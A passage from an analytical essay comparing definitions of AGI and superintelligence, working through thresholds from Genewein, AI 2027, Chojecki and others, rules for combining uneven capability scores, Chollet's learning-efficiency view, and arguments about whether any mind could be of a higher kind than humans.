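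They say that an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A group that size is about as large as a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have the technology and cultural resources of 2010, such as textbooks. The ASI should also be quicker than they are, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

If there are 20,000 experts, ten years of their work comes to 200,000 person-years, or 5,000 careers of 40 years each. The ASI would have to exceed the result within one year. To do the same amount of work in that time, a single mind would have to run 200,000 times as fast as an expert, or 2,000 copies would each have to run 100 times as fast.

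Person-years measure effort, not results, so an ASI might need far fewer of them. Many of the experts would probably duplicate one another's work, and a better thinker could avoid most of their dead ends. The time limit might be harder to meet. If the task is to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, somebody has to give patients the drug and wait, unless the machine can predict the answer reliably. The definition covers only "virtually all" tasks, so it allows a few exceptions, but much of science involves waiting.

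Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts to technology from a fixed date because people with better tools can do more. Without a limit, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, and then no machine could ever count as surpassing them. They judge that tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology could not build an ASI. This fits what happened in the decade after 2010, when researchers built AlphaGo and the early large language models but nothing close to a superintelligence. Bostrom's baselines avoid the same problem because he fixed them at about their 2014 levels.

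The report also considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an ASI is a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. The humans could always ignore the machine, so a machine that meets this standard must do at least about as well as they could without it. The definition needs no date, because the humans already have the best tool available, the machine itself.

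Genewein and colleagues think this would set a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. Chess suggests they are right. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, strong players working with a program could still beat programs playing alone. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless keep their first definition, partly because they find "obsolescence" misleading. Even if people had no thinking to add, an ASI would still need them in order to produce results that people find worthwhile.

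### Experts at everything

Genewein and colleagues place one further system between AGI and ASI. It matches human experts across a broad set of tasks but does not surpass them, and they say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. This seems reasonable, because no person is an expert in medicine, law, engineering and several hundred other fields at once.

Other authors use different names for very similar systems. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at expert level or beyond. Above that, it describes many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed. Chojecki's "Full AGI" matches human professionals in every family of tasks and can keep improving itself.

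The AI Futures Project largely avoids the term AGI and instead defines a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The practical test is whether the system could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

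One company could therefore announce AGI, and another a form of superintelligence, when they had built much the same machine.

### Twice the gap

In AI 2027, an ASI must lead the best human professional by twice as much as that person leads the median professional. How well an ASI must perform depends on how we measure a lead. Suppose the median programmer produces 1 unit of good work a day and the best produces 8. If we measure the lead by subtraction, the best leads by 7, so an ASI must lead the best by 14 and produce 22 units a day.

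Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap in doublings, as they explain when they define a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so an ASI needs six more, which brings it to 8 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 512 units. However, their explanation is inconsistent. They first say the AI's lead over the best researcher is "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median, and then say it is twice as great on a logarithmic scale. Here the first reading gives five doublings, or 256 units, and the second gives six, or 512. The two agree only if the best researcher is exactly four times as good as the median one.

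The AI Futures Project replaced this with a calculation in standard deviations:

1. Imagine drawing endless new people from the process that produced the real population, as if from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile among them.
3. Use a bell curve to convert that percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median.
4. Check whether the AI's lead over the best real human is twice that human's lead over the median.

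It also requires the lead at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, where the older definition required it at every one. In the model's short definition, "2x greater" means twice as great, since the formula behind it multiplies by two, though some readers might take it to mean three times as great.

If the best human is one in a million, which is 4.75 standard deviations above the median, an ASI must be 3 × 4.75, or about 14.3, standard deviations above the median. That would be an IQ of 314. On a bell curve, about one person in 5 × 10<sup>45</sup> would score that high, but only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived.

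This method has an advantage over Chalmers's comparison with a mouse because a percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so spacing the scale differently doesn't change the verdict. In the programmer example, the ASI's threshold depends on how output is distributed among humans. It is 22 units if output follows a bell curve, and 512 if the logarithm of output does.

But nobody can observe the shape of the distribution so far from the median. Suppose human brains have a maximum ability at some task, which nobody could exceed on any number of Earths. The bell curve would place a machine just above that maximum infinitely many standard deviations above the median, so the machine would count as superintelligent at that task even with a tiny lead. A pocket calculator may already exceed the human maximum at long multiplication. To use the definition, forecasters have to guess how human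 ability would be distributed beyond the level of anyone who has lived.

### A statistical lead over expert teams

Chojecki calls superintelligence AAI-5, where AAI stands for autonomous AI. He divides tasks into families and calculates a margin for each one:

m = (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>H</sub>) / σ<sub>Δ</sub>

Here q<sub>A</sub> is the AI's average quality score, from 0 to 1, and q<sub>H</sub> is the expert team's. σ<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores on each task, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2, which corresponds to about 95 per cent confidence that the lead is not due to chance.

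The 2 in this definition has nothing to do with being twice as good. Suppose the AI averages 0.81 and the experts 0.80, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Tasks in the family | σ<sub>Δ</sub> | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2 | Passes |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | Passes easily |

The AI is equally good in all three rows, and only our confidence in its lead has grown. With enough tasks, almost any consistent lead would pass. The margin is a sensible guard against luck, but it doesn't measure how far above the experts a machine is.

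The definition requires a sufficient margin in every family and also in at least 95 per cent of families. Chojecki acknowledges that the first condition makes the second redundant. He also allows the comparison group to be the best existing automated systems instead of human teams. Once machines are ahead, a new system might have to beat other machines rather than people.

AAI-5 also has conditions unrelated to people or quality. The system's rate of self-improvement must be steady or rising in at least 80 per cent of families. The system must also be cheap to run, coordinate well with other agents and keep adding useful new tools. A machine that outdid every research team in the world would not qualify if it was expensive to run or had stopped improving.

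Chojecki proves that a less capable system, which he calls "baby AGI", will eventually reach AAI-5 under certain assumptions. One is that the system's margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate until it is large enough. Since the proof assumes that machines will pull ahead of expert teams, it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that they will.

### One system, different verdicts

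Aguilera Briones tested several kinds of AGI definition on the claim that current systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim, while definitions based on learning new skills efficiently or on the full range of human mental abilities did not. He did the scoring alone, so others might score some cases differently, but the method is good and also works for superintelligence.

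Imagine a system that is slightly better than the best living person at every cognitive task and works ten times as fast. Its owner can afford to run 1,000 copies. It does not improve itself.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | ASI | It outperforms every human |
| Genewein and colleagues, expert groups | Not ASI | It would need about 20 years for the experts' ten years of work |
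| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | Not ASI | A large group of people could add a lot to its work |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Not ASI | Its lead over the best professional is too small |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI, not ASI | Its lead over the best humans is too small |
| Chojecki | Not AAI-5 | It does not improve itself |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not superintelligent | It is not "vastly" more capable |

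The 20-year figure assumes that a year of the system's work equals a year of an expert's. A thousand copies at ten times human speed do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, and the experts' project takes 200,000. The assumption underestimates the system a little, since it is better than an ordinary expert, but to finish within a year it would have to do 20 times as much as an expert in the same working time.

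Now suppose the owner buys more computers and runs 20,000 copies, which do 200,000 person-years of work in one year. If they coordinate as well as the experts would, the system reaches the main threshold of Genewein and colleagues, although no copy has become more intelligent. The system still doesn't meet the obsolescence definition, because 20,000 human experts would add about 10 per cent to its work. Its lead over the best humans at any one task hasn't changed, so it also doesn't meet the forecasters' definition of ASI.

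Conversely, a single copy of a mind 14 standard deviations above the median, running at human speed, might meet the AI Futures Project's quality requirement but take too long to complete the experts' project. It would probably also fail the older AI 2027 definition, because Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an ASI as roughly their "superhuman AI researcher" extended to every cognitive task, and that researcher has to work 30 times as fast as the best human.

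Some of this disagreement arises because the definitions measure different things. The gap definitions mainly measure quality of thought, while the expert-group definition measures how much a whole system can get done, so it includes what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. The verdict of Morris and colleagues is the hardest to accept. A machine barely better than the best human at each task would be extraordinary, but "superintelligence" usually means one that is far better.

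### Human performance as a moving target

Human performance changes, so a standard based on it changes too. A machine that outdid every accountant in 1975 might have lost ten years later to an accountant with a spreadsheet. Human performance can also fall. Morris and colleagues list the loss of skills through over-reliance as one risk of AI tools. If people stop practising navigation, for example, a machine could become superhuman at it without improving.

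Changes in who does a job can have a similar effect on the gap definitions, even if no individual gets better or worse. Suppose the weaker programmers leave the profession, so that the median rises from 1 unit a day to 2, while the best programmer still produces 8. The best is now two doublings above the median instead of three, so an ASI has to produce only 8 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 128 units a day instead of 512.

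The AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job. This keeps the threshold steady when people enter or leave a profession, but it requires estimating how well millions of people would do at jobs they never learned.

Despite the objection, a comparison with humans is meaningful if it specifies a date, just as economists choose a base year to account for changing prices. Genewein and colleagues chose 2010, and the AI Futures Project imagines putting its ASI into the world as it was in late 2025.

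The best date for setting the human standard depends on the purpose of the comparison. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people compared with a machine should have tools, including AI tools. They point out that we should decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. A fixed date is better for tracking progress over many years, since otherwise each improvement in AI tools would also raise the human standard.

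Unlike a base year for prices, a fixed date for the experts gives one side an advantage, because a machine built today has learned from what people published after 2010 and the imagined experts have not. If the task were to find a good way to predict the shapes of proteins, the machine could recall how AlphaFold does it. A fair test needs unsolved problems, but nobody knows how far 20,000 experts would have got with them.

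The best available evidence would be a machine solving a problem that was already well known around 2010 and that people have since failed to solve for well over ten years, even with better tools. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from about 2009 and concerns the speed of quantum computers. However, far fewer than 20,000 experts had been working on that conjecture, and an ASI would have to do as well at virtually everything else.

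## What does "general" require when abilities are uneven?

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether a system must outperform humans at all tasks, virtually all tasks or most tasks. The choice matters because the abilities of existing AI systems are very uneven. A system's capability profile lists its score for each ability, and researchers call the profile jagged when some scores are far above human ones and others far below. To decide whether a jagged system is general, or superintelligent, we need a rule for combining the scores.

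### Rules for combining scores

Suppose the best human scores 1 on each of five abilities, and a system scores 5 on four of them but only 0.2 on the fifth.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Ahead of the best human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 0.2) ÷ 5 | 4.04 | Yes, by a factor of four |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 0.2 | 2.63 | Yes |
| Share of abilities | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% | On most, but not on all |
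| Harmonic mean | 5 ÷ (4 × 1/5 + 1/0.2) | 0.86 | No, slightly behind |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 0.2 | No, far behind |

The three means and the minimum belong to one family, as Fourati (2025) explains in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. To combine *n* scores, raise each to a power *p*, take the mean of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*. The ordinary mean has *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean has *p* = −1. The geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as *p* falls towards minus infinity. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Our system scores 1, level with the best human, when *p* is about −0.86. It is superhuman at −0.8 and subhuman at −0.9, and it is hard to argue for one exponent over the other.

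Good's "all" and the AI 2027 requirement of a lead at every cognitive task are minimum rules, meaning that a system qualifies only if its lowest score passes. Bostrom, Genewein and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project all say "virtually all", which requires a system to pass on a share of tasks. Morris and colleagues' "most" also sets a share, which they think should be very high. The Legg-Hutter measure is a weighted mean, so reward in some environments can make up for failure in others. Imas and colleagues use the harmonic mean for workers in a firm.

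Most people would probably take "virtually all" to mean more than 80%, so our system would fail. If the threshold were 95%, a system could qualify by leading on 95 abilities out of 100, even if it lacked the other five completely. Counting the share of abilities also ignores the size of each shortfall, since a score of 0.99 counts as a miss just as 0.2 does.

The share also depends on how we divide up abilities. Suppose we split each of the four strong abilities into ten narrower ones, such as mathematics into algebra and geometry, and leave the weak one whole. The system now leads on 40 abilities out of 41, or 98%, although it hasn't changed. By contrast, a longer list makes the minimum rule harder to satisfy, because every mind has more chances to fail. There will always be some task that one person does better than anyone else, such as reading her husband's handwriting.

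Bostrom's full phrase is "virtually all domains of interest", which lets us ignore an ability like handwriting. But it leaves unclear how to treat an ability that many others depend on. Suppose there are ten basic faculties, every task needs three of them, and all 120 combinations are equally common. A system that lacks one faculty has 90% of the faculties but can do only 84 of the 120 kinds of task, or 70%. So a lead in virtually all faculties is a weaker requirement than a lead in virtually all tasks.

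### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

Anyone who wants to apply these rules needs a list of abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take theirs from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory comes from over a century of factor analysis, the method that also gave psychologists *g*, and it divides general intelligence into broad abilities and then into narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They test ten broad domains and give each of them ten points:

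| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

One test of memory storage is to ask the system to summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before. Retrieval covers how readily and accurately a system recalls what it knows, and both models lost points there for making things up.

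These scores are now out of date and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Fourati objects that adding up scores across domains lets strengths hide complete failures. He calculates an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the published total, but a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0. He prefers to average the generalized mean over all exponents *p* from −1 (harmonic) to 1 (arithmetic), which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

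The objection is weaker against the definition of AGI itself. No domain can earn more than ten points, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten domains. This holds under every rule in Fourati's family, and the rules differ only in how far below 100% they place a system that falls short.

Fourati's own numbers also depend on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces every zero with one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. He argues that 24% is realistic because it is closer than 58% is to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are not on the same scale.

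He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30%. The ordinary mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to roughly 55%. A large increase might be right for memory, because so many other abilities depend on it, but the geometric mean would rise just as much if musical ability had gone from 0 to 30% instead. None of these formulas accounts for which abilities limit the others.

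Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired by "amnesia", so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They are also wary of workarounds they call "capability contortions", such as putting a user's entire history into the model's working memory each time to make up for its inability to remember anything between sessions. They expected this to break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anthropic now describes its model Claude Fable 5.2 as working on ambiguous problems for days, so workarounds of some kind have gone further than they expected, even if the model has nothing like human memory.

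Their paper also repeats Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so a system could, oddly, be a superintelligence without being an AGI. Musical judgement is worth one point in the auditory domain, so a system far ahead of humans at everything else but unable to tell which of two notes is higher would score 99%. It would lead in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires, but fall one point short of AGI.

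### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has a different list. Burnell and colleagues name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Their protocol for testing a system has three stages:

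1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent party should check them. They should vary in format and in difficulty for humans.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Find the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, and report the ten percentages as a profile, with the uncertainty in each.

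The second stage is the main improvement on Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare systems with an imagined well-educated adult. The framework is still mostly a plan, because its three sample profiles describe hypothetical systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced it, good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

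The same system would score differently on the two lists. Hendrycks and colleagues devote three of their ten domains to memory, while Burnell and colleagues give it one faculty. If we merge those three domains into one and weight the resulting eight equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as a domain, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Only the DeepMind list, by Burnell and colleagues, treats social skills as a separate faculty.

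Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentages into one number, but they single out two profiles as milestones, one above the human median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. Both depend on the system's weakest faculty, and few people would meet even the first. If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, which raises that share, but if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would still be only one in 11.

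People's abilities are uneven too, so a machine could fail this test while being more even than most people. Burnell and colleagues are surely right that a system below the median on any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, but the same is true of nearly everyone.

### Levels of generality

Morris and colleagues classify every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel reply that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They define five levels of generality, plus a G.0 below them for a system that can do nothing in any domain.

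| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game, without transferring the skill even to similar ones |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different abilities |
| G.4 | Work successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks |

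On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, AlphaGo is at G.1. AlphaZero, which plays three board games, would presumably be at G.2, though the word "narrow" covers both systems. ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3 because it could translate, give advice and look up information, though it mastered none of these tasks. The levels measure breadth but are vague about quality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly compensate by also rating agents on autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals. AlphaGo, for example, ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy.

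The scale separates systems of the past decade well but is less useful near the top. A system that could work in 51% of human domains and one that could work in 99% would both be at G.4. Most definitions of superintelligence begin at "virtually all" domains, which lies somewhere in that range, so the levels don't mark that threshold.

### Generality as speed of learning

All these schemes score what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be helpless when it meets a new one. He defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of three things:

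- Priors are what the system knows or has built in before it starts.
- Experience is the practice it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the tasks differ from what it has practised.

Chollet's measure of intelligence, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) describes it, is roughly the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 10 million. They would rank equally in a chess tournament, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. Alexander's blind agent, which repeats recorded moves, would score badly because it had all its abilities from the start.

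*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* infers that a more intelligent agent is always more generally intelligent, since it can learn a broader range of skills. This doesn't quite follow. A person can pick up languages quickly and mathematics slowly, so learning speeds can be as uneven as skills. Combining those speeds into one number for the whole "scope of tasks" still requires choosing a rule.

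Intelligence may also involve more than learning. If a brain injury left a brilliant mathematician unable to form lasting memories, she might learn almost nothing new and still reason better than her doctors. Few people would say she had lost her intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

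*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposes replacing the concept of AGI with one centred on learning. A system has superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, if it can learn "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It need not have any of these skills yet. Because the list of possible skills is endless, the paper proposes measuring how fast a system acquires new skills instead of testing them one by one.

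The paper calls this definition most similar to Chollet's, but a system can learn quickly without learning efficiently. Suppose a program needs 10 million games to learn chess well and plays 1,000 a second, while a person needs 500 games that last an hour each. The program finishes in under three hours and the person takes 500, but the program needs 20,000 times as many games. The paper also mentions efficiency under realistic limits on resources, without specifying whether speed or efficiency should count when they conflict. Speed matters more to an employer. Efficiency matters more where experience is scarce, as in surgery, because trainees have few patients to practise on.

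A definition based on performance can also cover the ability to learn if it allows the system time to prepare. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a system three months to get ready for remote jobs. That seems a sensible compromise, because it doesn't matter much whether a machine can do a job today or needs three months to learn it.

### The human range of tasks

Chollet thinks we should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar starting knowledge. The SAI paper rejects this because it regards humans as specialists. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better than he does are no longer difficult to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. In the paper's view, we think of ourselves as generalists only because we seldom notice the tasks we are bad at.

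The paper reports an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. They say the argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions.

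This answer would make every physical mind a specialist. Almost all possible functions have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise a table. A function with 100 yes-or-no inputs would need a table with about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, which neither a person nor any existing computer could store. If failing at such tasks makes us specialists, the word "specialist" no longer separates a person from AlphaGo.

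The stronger reply is that human tasks are the ones people care about. Someone who asks whether a machine is general usually wants to know whether it could do what people do, not whether it can memorise a random table. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggested giving more weight to tasks of human interest. The SAI paper concedes much of this. It counts non-human tasks only if they have "utility", which it leaves undefined, though it mentions economic value and agreement in society as candidates, both of which depend on what people want. SAI also measures performance against humans, since the system has to learn to exceed us.

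The paper is still right that a list of human abilities is too short. People care a great deal about some tasks that nobody can do unaided, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Burnell and colleagues admit that their list of faculties leaves out abilities some machines already have, such as sensing distance with lasers. The best scope for a definition of superintelligence is therefore probably the tasks people want done, whether or not any human can do them.

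The paper also argues that generality is inefficient. With limited resources, a system that learns only to fold proteins should beat one that also learns to fold laundry at protein folding. But the paper allows an exception for general systems with specialised parts. A general system can also run a specialist program, as an accountant uses a calculator. Whether it then counts as good at the task depends on what we test. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. On that approach, developers can use specialisation to build a general system instead of having to choose between the two.

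### Uneven results in late 2026

The most capable models still have uneven abilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of one model that had solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, judges rated the model's work at least as good as the human professional's on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

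If a second, equally good freelancer redid every project, judges would rate the new work at least as good in half the cases or a little more, depending on how often they called a tie. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that the model is 41.3% as good as a freelancer. The score is also a large improvement on the 2.5% that the best agent achieved in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. Anthropic gives 21.3% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gains came from one model replacing another, so they are poor evidence that any single system learns quickly in Chollet's sense.

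Anthropic also reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a test of operating a computer and 64.9% on simulated robotics. We can't conclude that it is better at using computers than at controlling robots, because the computer test may be easier. To compare the two abilities, we need human scores on both tests, which is why the DeepMind protocol has a second stage.

Comparing two models on the same tests is safer. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2, or the version of it with fewer restrictions, beats Opus 5.5 on every measure except an Elo rating of business documents, where it scores 1785 to Opus's 1800. That gap means Opus would win about 52% of direct comparisons. The cautious rule requires one system to be at least as good at everything, so even this small difference leaves the two models unranked. "Virtually all" avoids this problem, which is the best reason to accept such a vague phrase.

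Abilities can be uneven even inside one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents did worse on longer tasks. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Monitoring training runs and writing the code that runs finished models both need planning, memory and reasoning, so a profile of ten broad faculties might not reveal the gap between them.

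The mean of 79% and 25% is 52%, and the harmonic mean is 38%. If a project needs one task of each kind, and success at one doesn't affect success at the other, the agents finish it alone 0.79 × 0.25 of the time, or about 20%. If a human engineer writes the difficult code, the figure can rise to 79%. So the right rule for combining the scores depends partly on who else is working. A system's strengths matter most when people can cover its weaknesses, and a mean may then understate its value. But something close to the minimum is a better guide if the system has to work alone, because failure at its weakest necessary skill can make the whole project fail.

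## Could a higher kind of mind be out of human reach at any speed?

Vinge expected that no amount of time would give a dog human insight, and Bostrom's quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence roughly as ours surpasses that of other animals. People often fail to find an answer but understand it once somebody explains it, as most do with school geometry. A mind that only finds such answers sooner could be a faster mind of our own kind. A mind would be of a higher kind, in the sense used here, if it understood things that no human could, even with unlimited time and a patient teacher.

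### A person with pencil and paper

The case against any such mind starts from Turing's 1936 analysis of what a clerk does when calculating on paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, remembers which stage the work has reached, consults a rule, writes a symbol and moves on. Turing argued that any calculation with definite rules breaks down into steps like these. He also showed that one fixed set of rules is enough for all such calculations, because a machine that follows those rules, called a universal machine, can read a description of any other such machine and imitate it.

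A person can follow the rules of a universal machine, so if a superintelligent mind is a computer program, a person could carry out every step by hand and reach the same answers. On this view, a better mind can only be a faster one with more memory. Bostrom grants in a note to his 2014 book that people can solve every computable problem in this sense.

The argument depends on having a great deal of time. Suppose a task takes 10<sup>20</sup> steps, which is a reasonable number for a machine. A language model with a trillion weights performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so 10<sup>20</sup> operations are enough for about 50 million tokens.

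| Who does the work, without ever stopping | Time for 10<sup>20</sup> steps |
|---|---|
| One person, at one step a second | About 3 trillion years |
| One person thinking a million times faster | About 3 million years |
| Eight billion people, if the work divides perfectly | About 400 years |
| A supercomputer, at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second | 100 seconds |

Memory is a problem too. At 1,000 weights to a page, the model alone would fill a billion pages. These limits don't refute the argument, which allows for differences in speed and memory, but they do mean that many answers within our reach "in principle" are ones no human will ever work out by hand.

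### Following rules and understanding them

Even with unlimited time, someone can carry out a procedure without understanding the result. Suppose a chessboard is missing two opposite corner squares, and a clerk tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. After trying every arrangement, the clerk will report that it can't be done. Someone else might notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Like Spinoza's merchant, the clerk has the right answer but doesn't know why it is right, or whether a board 1,000 squares wide would be any different.

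A person who simulated a superintelligent mind by hand would be in the clerk's position. She would write out its answers and explanations without needing to know what any symbol meant. Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, although he doesn't. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man is only one part of that system and still doesn't understand Chinese himself.

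The pencil-and-paper argument would also imply that pigeons and mathematicians differ only in speed and memory, which hardly anyone would accept. Some universal machines have only about two dozen rules, such as "if you see this symbol at this stage, write that one and move left". A pigeon trained to follow these rules could carry out any computation, including a simulation of a mathematician, given enough paper and a very long life.

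A better version of the argument is that a person, unlike a pigeon, can read an explanation once the simulation has written it out. But this version needs a new premise, that people can understand any explanation any mind could write down, and Turing's results do not establish it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends something close to that premise in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans universal explainers, meaning they can create any explanation that any being could.

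Deutsch argues that universality tends to arrive suddenly. A script with one sign per word can express only the words that have signs, whereas an alphabet can spell every word in the language, including words nobody has coined yet. Calculating machines each did a narrow range of jobs until a change in design produced machines that could run any program. A computer from the 1950s can compute the same things as one from 2026, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold in their ability to explain things, and that there is no higher one.

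He can therefore accept that other animals lack something we have and still deny that any mind could be as far above us as we are above them. It would be suspicious if evolution had happened to stop at the highest of many grades of mind, but less so if there is only one threshold and we are past it.

Deutsch also thinks that believing in things no human could explain is much like believing in the supernatural. This is less convincing, because rats live among electric lights they will never understand, and those lights are not supernatural.

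The comparison with computers has a gap as well. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had defined exactly what it had to do. Nobody has defined an explanation that precisely, so nobody can prove that people are able to create all of them. The meaning of "able to create" is also unclear. A program that printed every possible text in order of length would eventually print every explanation that anyone could write in English, along with far more nonsense. The hard part is recognising the good ones. Deutsch thinks we do this by guessing, criticising and testing. Those methods have worked very well for a few centuries, but that doesn't show that they will always work.

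An explanation that people could not learn would count against Deutsch. For example, AI systems might use a theory to make correct predictions and teach it to AI systems of a different design in an hour, while the best human students failed to learn it after decades with every possible aid. Deutsch could always say that the students needed more time, but that answer would become less convincing with every decade.

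### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans can't solve the mind–body problem. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. The property may still be real, as electrons are even though a monkey's mind is closed to them. Extra speed would not help a closed mind, because the mind would only form more concepts of the kinds it already forms.

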